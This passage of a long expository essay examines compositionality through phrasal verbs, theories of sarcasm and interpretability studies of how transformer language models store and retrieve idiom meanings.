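Her example is "fix up", which means prepare in "she fixed a sandwich up for herself", repair in "fix up this old house", and matchmake in "fix her up with one of her exes". The first two senses inherit their content from "fix" and their suggestion of completion from "up". The third, which "fix" can't mean alone, is linked to the other senses of "fix up" but not to "fix". General information applies by default and specific information overrides it, just as people expect fruit to taste sweet but make an exception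 for lemons.

"Fix up a house" can have its own entry in this network even though it follows the general pattern. "Fix up" in the sense of "matchmake" needs an entry because its meaning does not follow from any general pattern.

### Recording the brain's response to "up"

Brain recordings support the idea that people store regular phrasal verbs as well as idiomatic ones. In *Heating up or cooling up the brain?*, Cappelle, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller (2010) played verbs to people who were told to ignore them. The verbs recurred often, with only an occasional "up" or "down", and the researchers measured the brain's magnetic response to these rare particles.

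The brain responds to an unexpected sound with a signal called the mismatch negativity. Earlier studies found that this signal is larger for parts of existing words than for parts of invented ones, but smaller for words in grammatical combinations than in ungrammatical ones. The two accounts of phrasal verbs therefore seem to lead to opposite predictions. If people store "rise up" as a unit, "up" should produce a larger signal in that phrase than in the non-existent "fall up". If they assemble it by a rule of grammar, the signal should be smaller.

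The response was larger, and the difference appeared within 200 milliseconds. This was true for both literal combinations such as "rise up" and metaphorical ones such as "heat up". Hanna, Cappelle and Pulvermüller (2017), in *Spread the word*, found the same pattern when the verb and particle were separated.

The prediction of a smaller response is debatable, because "fall up" is arguably strange in meaning rather than ungrammatical. But if people assembled every phrasal verb from scratch, it would be hard to explain why familiar ones produce a larger response. People seem to store "rise up" even though its meaning is predictable, which fits Socolof and colleagues' proposal that storage and unusual meaning are independent.

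### Why particles are difficult for vectors

A static vector for "up" has to represent the direction in "fly up", the completion in "eat up", the preposition in "up the chimney" and whatever "up" does in "give up". The word is also so common that the words around it may be little help in telling which use is meant. That would explain the poor results for particles in Gong and colleagues' test.

Giving the whole phrasal verb its own vector avoids the ambiguity of the particle, but the phrase can still have more than one meaning. It also requires finding the phrase in the text. Merging neighbouring words, as Mikolov and colleagues did for "Boston Globe", works for "look up the number" but misses "look the number up", where the object separates the verb from the particle and can be several words long.

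Transformers can represent each occurrence of a particle separately, but word order still matters. In "she looked up the number" and "she looked up the chimney", a left-to-right model processes "up" before it reaches the noun. Its hidden state at "up" is therefore identical in the two sentences, and its hidden states can differ only from the noun onward. In "she looked the number up", the model has already processed the object when it reaches the particle.

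McCarthy, Keller and Carroll (2003), in *Detecting a Continuum of Compositionality in Phrasal Verbs*, measured the compositionality of phrasal verbs using an automatically built thesaurus, which lists each verb's nearest neighbours in meaning. The fewer neighbours a phrasal verb shares with its plain verb, the more the particle has probably changed the meaning, so "give up" should share fewer with "give" than "eat up" does with "eat". Some of their measures correlated significantly with human rankings of compositionality. This supports treating compositionality as a matter of degree, though it doesn't identify what the particle contributes.

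For 150 common phrasal verbs, Donati and Strapparava compared a vector learned for the whole phrase with the sum of the vectors for its words. They measured the cosine between each of these and words for the phrasal verb's meanings. For "take out" and "remove", the cosine was 0.39 with the whole-phrase vector and 0.29 with the sum of ordinary vectors for "take" and "out". They also summed vectors that kept particles apart from prepositions, which gave only 0.24. They trained those vectors on a different and much smaller collection of text, so the lower cosine does not show that separating the uses is a bad idea.

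They then asked whether the particle matters more than the verb, as the cognitive account suggests. With the ordinary vectors, the sum for "take out" was closer to "take". With the vectors that separated particles, it was closer to "out", which Donati and Strapparava interpret as support for the cognitive account. However, the comparison can't test this when the phrase vector is itself a sum. If v is the verb's vector, p is the particle's and θ is the angle between them, then

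cos(v + p, v) − cos(v + p, p) = (‖v‖ − ‖p‖)(1 − cos θ) / ‖v + p‖

The result is positive whenever the verb's vector is longer and negative whenever the particle's is, so the test measures only which vector is longer. The separately learned phrase vectors avoid this problem. In that collection, "take out" was closer to "take" (0.48) than to "out" (0.37), but the vector for "out" excluded its uses in phrasal verbs, which biases the comparison toward the verb.

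### Tests of language models

Context helps a great deal in recognising phrasal verbs. In *Still a Pain in the Neck*, Shwartz and Dagan (2019) tested whether a classifier could tell when a verb and a following word such as "on" or "up" formed a phrasal verb. The 1,348 sentences covered 23 phrasal verbs built from "take", "make", "have", "get", "do" and "give". No verb in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences, so the classifier couldn't simply learn which verbs usually form phrasal verbs.

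The best classifier with static vectors was right 60.5% of the time. BERT, whose contextual vectors can use the words on both sides of the particle, did best at 90.0%, close to the 93.8% that people achieved.

This tests recognition rather than understanding, because a classifier can identify "take on" as a phrasal verb without representing that it means "accept". In a related task, Shwartz and Dagan had a model label every phrase in a sentence by type. It labelled phrasal verbs with 85% accuracy but verbal idioms with only 8%, and the researchers concluded that it relied mostly on grammatical cues. They left out split phrases such as "turn the TV off", so the task avoided one of the main difficulties.

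Few studies have tested recent language models specifically on phrasal verbs. Translation provides some evidence about meaning, because a literal translation of an idiomatic phrasal verb is often wrong. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, tested eight systems translating from English into seven languages. The systems translated sentences with phrasal verbs worse than sentences without multiword verbs, but the loss was smaller than for verbal idioms such as "spill the beans".

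They also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on 100 sentences of each kind in four languages. An automatic scorer rated the translations from 0 to 1. The table gives the average drop in score compared with ordinary sentences.

| System | Verbal idioms | Phrasal verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues write that even the strongest models still have this difficulty. Their figures support this for idioms but barely for phrasal verbs. However, the phrasal verbs in this test were built from the same six common verbs that Shwartz and Dagan used, and the sample doesn't separate transparent phrasal verbs from idiomatic ones, so models could still find rare idiomatic combinations difficult.

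Liu and colleagues' example of a translation error is also mild. A system translated "breaking up", in a sentence about relationships, as the Spanish "romper" ("to break"). They call this too literal, but Spanish speakers do use "romper" for couples who separate.

Good translations don't reveal how a model represents the particle. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) investigate that representation in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*. They start from an experiment in which people responded whenever they heard "up". Responses were slower in very common phrases than in moderately common ones, possibly because "up" is harder to pick out of a phrase stored as a whole.

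For the language models, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the hidden state of the preposition "up" from the hidden states of other words. They then applied it to "up" in phrasal verbs. A lower score means that "up" looks less like the preposition. They compared the scores with the frequency of each phrase and with its predictability, defined as

log [ count(verb + up) / (count(verb) − count(verb + up)) ]

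If "up" follows a verb in 200 of its 1,000 occurrences, the predictability is log(200/800), or about −1.39.

The main model was OLMo-3 7B, tested on 4,081 combinations. Three small models were also trained on 150 million tokens, less text than a person has encountered by college age. In all four models, frequent and predictable phrases made "up" look less like the preposition. The effect of predictability was much stronger in OLMo. Whisper, a speech recognition model, showed the same pattern in the part that produces text, but less clearly in the part that processes sound.

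Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models store frequent phrases as wholes. The hidden state for "up" does change in more predictable phrases, but it remains easy to recognise as "up", so the whole phrase has not replaced its parts. For an average phrase, OLMo's score corresponds to odds of about 3,800 to 1 that the word is "up". For a phrase one standard deviation more predictable, the odds are still about 250 to 1.

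Another explanation is that "up" has a different sense in common phrasal verbs. To address this, the researchers trained a second classifier on both the preposition and words that contain the letters "up", such as "cup" and "puppy". Frequency had the same effect as before in all the text models. The effect of predictability remained in OLMo, but among the three small models it disappeared in the smallest and reversed in the largest.

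This doesn't rule out a difference in sense, because neither classifier learned from examples of "up" as a particle. If "up" has a separate sense of completion, its hidden state could differ from both the preposition and the "up" in "puppy" even if the model stored no phrases. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare phrases of similar frequency and predictability but different transparency. Houghton and colleagues don't measure transparency, so their results can't show whether "up" changes more in "give up" than in an equally familiar phrase where it only adds completion.

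## What kind of failure sarcasm is

Suppose someone has jammed the office printer for the third time and a colleague says, "Great job, you broke it again." Every word keeps its usual meaning. "Great" combines with "job" as it does with "film", and the result is praise. The remark works as a complaint only because the hearer recognises the praise and sees that it can't be sincere.

Sarcasm, unlike an idiom, still works when its words are replaced with synonyms. The annoyed colleague could say "nice work", "well done" or "what a superb performance", but "kick the pail" can't mean "die". A hearer who doesn't know that "superb" is a term of praise will miss the sarcasm, whereas people can learn what "kick the bucket" means without thinking about buckets.

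The sentence meaning of the remark is therefore regular. The words and grammar don't determine the speaker's meaning, and there are three well-known accounts of how hearers get to it from the sentence meaning. Most of the literature is about verbal irony, which includes friendly teasing as well as sarcasm, the critical kind.

### Reversal, echo and pretence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained irony through the expectations people bring to conversation. One of these, the maxim of quality, is that speakers try to tell the truth. A sarcastic "Great job" breaks this maxim so openly that the speaker can't be trying to deceive anyone. The hearer assumes the speaker has a point, looks for something else the remark could convey, and settles on the opposite of what the words mean.

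Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, repeat a common objection that Grice doesn't explain how the hearer gets to the opposite of the literal meaning, or why a rational speaker would convey it so indirectly. The hearer often knows the opposite already, too, as the person standing next to the jammed printer knows that it was a bad job.

Sarcastic remarks that are literally true are even harder for Grice's account to explain. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) discuss a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, so she has said nothing false, and she doesn't mean that she dislikes them. Even if she breaks the maxim of relevance instead, reversing her words still gives the wrong message.

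Sperber and Wilson think that an ironic speaker echoes a thought while rejecting it, and that no reversal is involved. The thought may be something another person just said, as when a friend promises to be ready by five and gets the reply "Sure, you'll be ready at five". It may also be a general norm or a thought the speaker attributes to someone. Sperber and Wilson point to a textbook example in which someone worries about a Soviet oil blockade and is told that "Britain rules the seas". The textbook presents this as a standard case of reversal and doesn't mention that the reply echoes a patriotic song.

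Often, however, nobody has said or thought anything like the sarcastic remark. Nobody expected a great job from the person at the printer. Sperber and Wilson answer that people always want things to go well, so sarcastic praise can always echo that wish. This makes the notion of an echo very broad, but it predicts that criticism meant as praise needs a more specific source, because nobody wants things in general to go badly. "John was certainly knocked out early", said after John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, works only if somebody expected or wanted him to lose. The theory thus explains why people use praise to blame much more often than the reverse.

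Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) had earlier tested an echo theory with a reading task in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. They reasoned that if irony is an echo, readers should need something earlier for it to echo, while a reversal needs no source. They concluded that the reversal theory is inadequate. Such tests are less decisive under the broader notion of an echo, because a general wish for things to go well can serve as the source in every story.

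The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed in 1984 that the speaker is pretending. The colleague at the printer pretends to be someone foolish enough to admire the damage, and expects the hearer to recognize the pretense. This easily explains the mother's remark, since she is pretending to be a mother looking at a clean room. Sperber and Wilson have to say that she echoes the idea that her sentence would be relevant here, which stretches the notion of an echo much further.

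Pretence alone doesn't explain why the tennis joke fails if nobody expected John to lose, because a speaker can still pretend to be someone who did. Popa-Wyatt (2014) argues that an account of irony needs both ideas. On this view, the speaker pretends to have one thought, perhaps a caricature, to mock a real or possible thought that resembles it.

Sarcastic questions are also easier to explain as echo or pretence than as reversal, because a question is neither true nor false and has no obvious opposite. Camp, in *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, gives the example "How old did you say you were?" The speaker may be pretending to need the answer, but the question conveys something much vaguer than the opposite of a statement. It could mean that the hearer is being childish, or is too old for whatever is going on. Camp still holds that sarcasm inverts meaning, but takes a broader view of what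 meaning is. On such a view, someone who says "thanks for your help" to a person who sat and watched is inverting the gesture of thanking.

### Sarcasm inside the sentence

All three accounts seem to start from a complete utterance, which the hearer reinterprets. In 2012 the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that some sarcasm applies to only part of a sentence. In "Your fine friend is here", only "fine" is sarcastic, and the speaker is sincere about the friend's arrival.

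This is harder to deny in longer sentences. "If you come up with another brilliant idea like that, you're fired" is a sincere threat to fire someone for another idiotic idea, so the reversed meaning of "brilliant" seems to be part of the condition. If so, sarcasm contributes to the kind of content that composition is supposed to build from words and grammar.

Camp's explanation for such cases is a silent operator, Sarc, which speakers signal by their tone of voice. It takes the ordinary meaning of a word or phrase and returns a contrary that suits the context:

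Sarc(brilliant) = idiotic

The result then combines with the rest of the sentence by the usual rules.

*Embedding Irony and the Semantics/Pragmatics Distinction* (Popa-Wyatt, 2018) argues against one reply a follower of Grice could make, that the hearer interprets the threat as a whole, notices that it makes no sense, and infers a more sensible one. If the whole threat were ironic, the speaker would be mocking the belief that brilliant ideas get people fired, and nobody holds that belief. The whole threat also has no clear opposite. And if a bystander then says sarcastically, "Here comes another brilliant idea," the two remarks together imply that someone is about to lose their job, which makes sense only if the sarcasm belongs to the "if" clause.

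Reports of other people's beliefs also suggest that sarcasm can apply to part of a sentence. Popa-Wyatt distinguishes three readings of "Max thinks that George is a real genius". The speaker may be mocking the idea that Max believes this. Max may be in the habit of sarcastically calling George a genius. Or Max, who is never sarcastic, may think George is dim, and the speaker is reporting this sarcastically. On the last two readings, the reversal applies only to what Max thinks.

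But Popa-Wyatt doesn't accept Camp's operator either. The operator depends heavily on context, because the contrary of "brilliant" could be anything from "not brilliant" to "idiotic". Some words, such as names, have no contrary at all but can still be used sarcastically, as when colleagues say that "Quine" hasn't finished his paper and mean a pretentious philosopher called McPherson.

Her main objection is that the operator leaves out the ridicule. Suppose someone has just been sarcastic about George's intelligence. A listener can agree that calling George a genius is absurd, then add that we shouldn't be nasty about it. But a listener who sneers "George is a real genius" and then adds the same plea undermines it. The content is the same in both cases, so sarcasm must involve more than content. This is a good argument against treating Sarc as a complete theory, but it doesn't rule out an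 operator that supplies the content while the speaker's manner supplies the ridicule.

Popa-Wyatt prefers to extend Grice's account so that hearers can work out what a speaker implies by part of a sentence and use the result to interpret the rest. The choice between the two views matters for compositionality. If Sarc exists, the sincere and sarcastic versions of the threat differ in one part, so a function from parts and grammar can give them different meanings. The silent relation that some linguists add to "dog spoon" also gives such a function an extra part to work with. If hearers instead reason about the speaker partway through the sentence, the meaning of the threat's condition depends on something besides the parts and the grammar, which Szabó's "that's all" clause excludes.

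### From "like that's a good idea" to "yeah, right"

Camp's view is most convincing when the sarcasm has a fixed form. "Like that's a good idea", with the right intonation, can only mean that it isn't one. Such sentences even seem to count as negative in English grammar. "Ever" normally needs a negative or a question, so "He'd ever help" is ungrammatical, but "Like he'd ever help" is fine. The hearer doesn't have to infer the sarcasm, because "like" already marks it. Speakers can put almost any statement after "like", so this is a learned pattern with an open slot, much like "she typed her fingers off".

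Other sarcastic expressions have become set phrases. Sperber and Wilson discuss "Fat chance there is of Arsenal winning the Cup" and "A precious lot you care about my wallflowers", and remark that it is hard to imagine anyone meaning these literally. They compare them to dead metaphors such as "deep difficulties". Such a phrase starts as real irony, but after enough repetition hearers interpret it automatically, without noticing an echo. The irony can return if the context draws attention to it.

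Such phrases fail the synonym test in the same way as idioms. Replacing "fat" with "plump" in "fat chance" loses the meaning, and the phrase means much the same as "slim chance", although "fat" and "slim" are opposites. A dictionary can list it as meaning "very little chance".

"Yeah, right" is probably at an earlier stage of the same process. Both words express agreement, but the phrase on its own so often expresses disbelief that many hearers will take it that way unless the tone suggests otherwise. "Yes, that's correct" has no such default, though a speaker can make it sarcastic with some effort. "Yeah, right" is also still used sincerely, for example by someone following directions over the phone. So it is less like "fat chance" than like an idiom with a common literal reading, such as "hot dog", which can also mean a dog that is hot.

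A hearer can retrieve the meaning of some sarcastic remarks, such as "fat chance", from memory, but has to work out the meaning of others, such as "great job". Sperber and Wilson regard retrieval as a shortcut that skips this working out, since even the set phrases began as echoes.

### A listener who reasons about the speaker

Kao and Goodman turned this kind of inference into a calculation. Theirs is one of the Rational Speech Act models, in which a listener interprets a sentence by asking why a sensible speaker would have chosen it. The listener considers the state of the world (s), the speaker's feelings about it (A), and the topic the speaker wants to address (q). Feelings vary in valence (positive or negative) and arousal (how intense they are). The topic can be the state of the world, the valence or the arousal.

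The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who believes every sentence. The speaker's utility for a sentence u is

U(u | s, A, q) = log (probability that the literal listener gets q right after hearing u)

The speaker then chooses between sentences with probability

S(u | s, A, q) ∝ exp(λ U(u | s, A, q))

where λ controls how reliably the speaker picks the best one. At λ = 1, the value that fitted the data best, the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to get the topic right. Finally, the real listener combines this with prior knowledge and averages over the possible topics:

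L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) P(A | s) Σ P(q) S(u | s, A, q)

A reduced version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the weather can be terrible, bad, good or amazing, and there is one sentence for each. Terrible weather causes strong negative feelings, bad weather mild negative ones, good weather mild positive ones and amazing weather strong positive ones. The topic is the weather with probability 0.3, valence with probability 0.3 and arousal with probability 0.4, which are Kao and Goodman's fitted values. The table gives the probability that a speaker says "The weather is terrible".

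| Actual weather | Topic: weather | Topic: valence | Topic: arousal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| amazing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Only the last row produces irony. A speaker who is thrilled by the weather and wants to convey only how strong the feeling is can say either "amazing" or "terrible", because a literal listener would infer strong feelings from both. The speaker therefore says "terrible" half the time.

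The listener multiplies the weighted totals by what the view from the window suggests and rescales the results to add up to 1. The numbers in the "before" columns are invented.

| Weather | Sunny, before | Sunny, after "terrible" | Rainy, before | Rainy, after "terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| bad | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| good | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
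| amazing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the sun, "terrible" most likely means that the weather is amazing. In the rain, it most likely means that the weather is bad and the speaker is exaggerating. If arousal is not a possible topic, the last row of the first table becomes zero, and the listener in the sun has to conclude that the weather is terrible or bad. Kao and Goodman also found in their simulations that the model could handle exaggeration but not irony with valence alone. They checked that the listener wasn't ignoring the sentence and relying only on the visible weather. On a day that looked amazing, the model still interpreted "The weather is ok" to mean that the weather was neutral.

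They tested the model against people's judgments, using nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather. In one experiment, 49 people judged how a person looking at each view would rate the weather and feel about it. Their answers supplied the model's prior probabilities. In another, 59 people saw the same pictures and read what the person said to a friend, which included one of five adjectives from "terrible" to "amazing". These participants judged what the speaker really thought and felt. The table shows how closely several kinds of prediction correlated with their judgments over the 45 combinations of picture and sentence.

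| Basis for the prediction | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Picture alone | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Model with valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated ceiling, given noise | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model predicts valence about as well as the noise in the data allows. But much of the fit comes from the pictures, since a model that ignores the sentence already reaches correlations of 0.84 for valence and 0.79 for the weather. Kao and Goodman also chose the value of λ and the topic probabilities to fit the same judgments, though these are only three adjustable numbers for 45 combinations. The better evidence for their explanation is that adding arousal raises the correlation for valence from 0.79 to 0.96.

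Kao and Goodman acknowledge that the model includes neither echo nor pretence. Nothing in it makes ironic praise more common than ironic criticism, since the reduced version works just as well with "terrible" and "amazing" swapped throughout. Their data also raise a question for Sperber and Wilson. People gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 out of 1 for one of the sunny pictures, although the description mentioned nobody who had expected or wanted bad weather. Perhaps they imagined a gloomy forecast. They were also asked directly whether the remark was ironic, and judging a remark ironic isn't the same as finding it natural.

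The model doesn't extend easily to the example of the mother and the untidy room, because its sentences only describe the state of the world and the listener only has to decide how far to believe them. It fits "great job" better, because "great" conveys strong feeling and the listener can tell from the jammed printer that the feeling is negative.

### Which claim fails, and why storage doesn't help

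At the level of sentence meaning, an ordinary sarcastic remark is consistent with all three claims about composition. The words and grammar of "great job" determine its sentence meaning, a general rule produces that meaning, and the sum of the two word vectors may well come close to it. Even Kao and Goodman's listener needs this meaning, because the calculation starts from what someone who took the sentence literally would believe. The only possible exception is sarcasm inside a larger sentence, as in the threat about brilliant ideas, and that depends on whether Camp's operator exists.

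For speaker's meaning, sarcasm violates the weakest claim and therefore all three. The engineer who sincerely praises a colleague for breaking a prototype uses the same words and grammar as the annoyed colleague at the printer, but means something different. A better rule than addition wouldn't help without information about the speaker and the situation.

Storing phrases works for "hot dog" and "fat chance", but not for sarcasm in general. Speakers can use almost any sentence sarcastically, including ones nobody has said before, so no list could include them all. Knowing that a remark is sarcastic isn't enough to understand it either. A hearer who knows that "kick the bucket" is an idiom can rely on its stored meaning, but one who knows that "How old did you say you were?" is sarcastic still has to work out what the speaker means. A general rule to reverse the meaning of sarcastic sentences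 wouldn't help with that question, or with the mother's true statement about tidy children.

Sarcasm also comes in degrees. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony keeps telling the crowd that Brutus is an honourable man. Sperber and Wilson observe that his attitude becomes more ironic each time, although the words hardly change. A dictionary that listed one sincere and one sarcastic meaning for the sentence would miss the degrees in between.

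## How transformers store and retrieve the meaning of an idiom

A language model that understands "kick the bucket" must have stored the idiom's meaning in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It uses these weights to compute hidden states as it processes a text. Early studies tested whether the vector for a whole phrase differs from the vector predicted from its parts. More recent studies interfere with a model while it processes an idiom and measure whether this weakens the idiomatic or the literal reading.

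### Predicting a phrase from its parts

*Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested BERT and four similar models on pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity. The average of each phrase's hidden states matched the ratings well, but two phrases can seem similar because they share words. On 410 pairs with the same words in opposite orders, such as "law school" and "school law", the correlation with the ratings often fell to about zero. It stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences. The hidden states mostly encoded which words a phrase contained.

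In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) extended the question to phrases of any length. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences marked with their grammatical structure, and split each into two parts, such as "green eggs" and "and ham" for "green eggs and ham". They ran each phrase and its parts separately through BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT, then tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts.

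They tried the plain sum, either part alone, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant, and a small neural network. The weighted sum plus a constant did best in most cases:

r(ab) ≈ α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

Here r(a) and r(b) are the vectors of the parts, and β is a constant vector. The weights and β are the same for every phrase. For one kind of BERT vector, the right part had a larger weight (20) than the left (12). β probably helps because these models' vectors all point in similar directions, and β can add the direction they share.

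If a model stores a special meaning for an idiom, the idiom's vector should be harder to predict from its parts. Liu and Neubig therefore scored each phrase's compositionality by the cosine between its predicted and actual vectors. They compared these scores with the ratings three human annotators gave 1,001 phrases, from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The collection matches each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammar and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". In older collections, the literal phrases tended to be more common, so a model could seem to detect idioms when it was only detecting rare phrases.

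The scores hardly agreed with the ratings. Across eight combinations of model and vector, the highest rank correlation was 0.19, and several were close to zero. When Liu and Neubig compared idioms with their matched phrases, the best vectors gave the idiom the lower score in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. People rated "gravy train" and "shrinking violet" among the least compositional phrases, but one model's scores placed "advertisement revenue" in that group.

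These are small models from around 2020, and Liu and Neubig examined only the last layer. The meaning of an idiom might be easier to find in an earlier layer, or it might make up so little of the vector that cosine similarity doesn't detect it. Finding it requires tracing how the model represents the phrase layer by layer.

### How a layer changes a vector

At each layer of a transformer, attention and then a feed-forward network add their outputs to a token's vector. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, write the update for one token as

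x(new) = x(old) + a + m

where x is the token's hidden state, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the feed-forward network. That second output is

m = W₂ σ(W₁(x(old) + a))

W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned numbers, and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The final hidden state is therefore a sum, but not of word meanings, because the nonlinearity σ lets a layer add something for two words together that it would not add for either alone.

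Suppose, as an invented example, that one entry of a token's vector, B, is 1 if the token is "bucket" and 0 otherwise. Attention sets another entry, K, to 1 if "kick" came shortly before and 0 otherwise. One unit of the feed-forward network computes K + B − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. It then multiplies a vector d, which represents dying, by the result and adds the product to the token's vector.

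| Phrase | K | B | K + B − 1 | Amount of d added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill the pail | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| fill the bucket | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| kick the pail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kick the bucket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither "kick" nor "bucket" adds any of d without the other, so summing their separate contributions can't predict their combined effect. The unit responds to the word "bucket" rather than the concept, so "kick the pail" adds none of d. The unit is similar to Westerståhl's atom, an idiom entered in the vocabulary as a single item. A real model is unlikely to devote one unit to one idiom, but the same principle applies when many units together encode the idiom.

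Transformers have to combine tokens in this way even without idioms, because they split many ordinary words into pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that early layers put these pieces back together. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence for this from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the first few layers, the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "northeastern" or "Neil Young", loses information about the individual tokens. The study suggests that idioms such as "break a leg" may also be stored as units, but its main result is for words and names. An idiom with a plausible literal reading may well behave differently, because a model that discarded the idiom's individual words could not recover that reading.

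### Completing an idiom from memory

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses idioms to study how models recall memorised text. The researchers gave GPT-2 and BERT all but the last word of an idiom, such as "make a mountain out of a", and checked whether the model predicted "molehill". They used only idioms of at least four words, and removed those whose last word a model could guess from part of the phrase or from a word in it similar to the answer. A correct answer to any of the remaining 814 therefore almost certainly comes from memory. The larger of the two GPT-2 models completed 48% of them, and the larger BERT model completed 37%.

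To find out when the answer emerges, the researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next word, which a model normally does only after its last layer. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word typically started thousands of places down the ranking. It ranked first while its probability was still close to zero, and only in later layers did its probability rise sharply, to over 0.6 on average. In ordinary text, and in idioms that the model got wrong, the predicted word's probability reached only about 0.2, and the rise in rank was less distinct from the rise in probability.

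Haviv and colleagues then disabled most of the feed-forward output of GPT-2 medium, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Disabling it in the first layer changed the answer for all 100 memorised idioms they tested. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and disabling it in the upper layers rarely changed the answer. They conclude that the model retrieves memorised phrases in its early layers.

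"Early" is a generous description, because in GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the right word kept rising in the model's ranking until about layer 20. The knockout experiments also didn't include ordinary sentences for comparison, so the first layer may be necessary for processing any text. The task tests memory for words, and a model could complete "make a mountain out of a molehill" without representing that it means exaggerating a problem. Haviv and colleagues found the same two phases when GPT-2 recalled facts, such as a person's native language, so the process doesn't seem specific to idioms.

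### Removing the figurative reading

Oh and colleagues designed a test that depends on what the idiom means. They chose 245 idioms whose literal readings people also find plausible, and put each into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The model's likely continuations are "old" and "sick" if it has the figurative reading, and "angry" and "mad" if it has the literal one.

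They chose the continuations automatically. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative and a literal paraphrase of each sentence, in this case with "die" and "kick the container". The researchers then compared the larger model's predictions for the next word after each paraphrase. The 20 words that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the figurative set, and the 20 that the literal paraphrase favoured most became the literal set. A sentence's figurative score F is the total probability of the first set, and its literal score L is the total probability of the second:

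F(s) = Σ p(c | s), for every word c in the figurative set

L(s) = Σ p(c | s), for every word c in the literal set

Their main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, numbered from 0. In a knockout, they replaced the output of attention or the feed-forward network in one layer, only at the idiom's tokens, with its average over all the idiom sentences. This removes whatever is particular to "kick the bucket" but leaves a fairly typical vector in its place.

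Knocking out attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Knocking out the feed-forward networks in layers 0 to 2 also made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely. From layer 4 onwards, neither kind of knockout had much effect.

The rise in the literal score is useful evidence because general damage to the model should harm both readings. Some of the rise is automatic, since probabilities add up to 1 and words like "angry" are common after "he was so". But the probability that the figurative words lost could have gone to any word in the vocabulary, and the 20 literal words gained about half as much as the figurative words lost.

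Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 0 had a large effect on both the idioms and the paraphrases, so that layer seems to matter for words in general. In layer 1, the effect was significantly larger for idioms than for paraphrases. This comparison, which Haviv and colleagues' knockouts lacked, makes a stronger case that early layers do something particular to idioms.

Knockouts after layer 4 have no effect, which means that later layers add little of importance at the idiom's own tokens. The model may still be using the information already there, because a knockout in layer 8 removes only what layer 8 adds and leaves everything from the earlier layers in the vector.

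Attention consists of several heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. Oh and colleagues disabled the heads one at a time and selected 20 whose removal weakened the figurative reading and strengthened the literal one. Eighteen of them were in the first four layers.

To test whether these components could produce the figurative reading, the researchers copied their outputs, along with those of the early feed-forward networks, from the model's run on the idiom sentence ("kick the bucket") into its run on the literal paraphrase ("kick the container"). On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying outputs from randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

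However, only 4 of the 20 random heads were in the first four layers, and the knockouts had already shown that later layers hardly matter at these tokens. Other early heads would have made a better comparison. The transplant may also have carried over the word "bucket", leaving the rest of the model to retrieve the idiom from it. The change in the figurative score also had a standard deviation of 0.49, almost three times the average, so the score probably fell for many of the idioms.

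### Two routes to the next word

The model has to predict the word after "so", several tokens after the idiom. Information about the idiom can reach "so" directly, through attention to the idiom's tokens, or indirectly, through the tokens in between, such as "because". Oh and colleagues suspected that the figurative and literal readings take different routes, since after layer 4 the hidden state at "because" resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one.

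They tested this with more transplants. They changed the route through "because" by replacing the hidden state at that token with the one from a paraphrase. They changed the direct route by replacing the idiom's hidden states and restoring the original state at "because". The table gives the largest change in each score at any layer.

| Route changed | Source of the transplant | Figurative score | Literal score |
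|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
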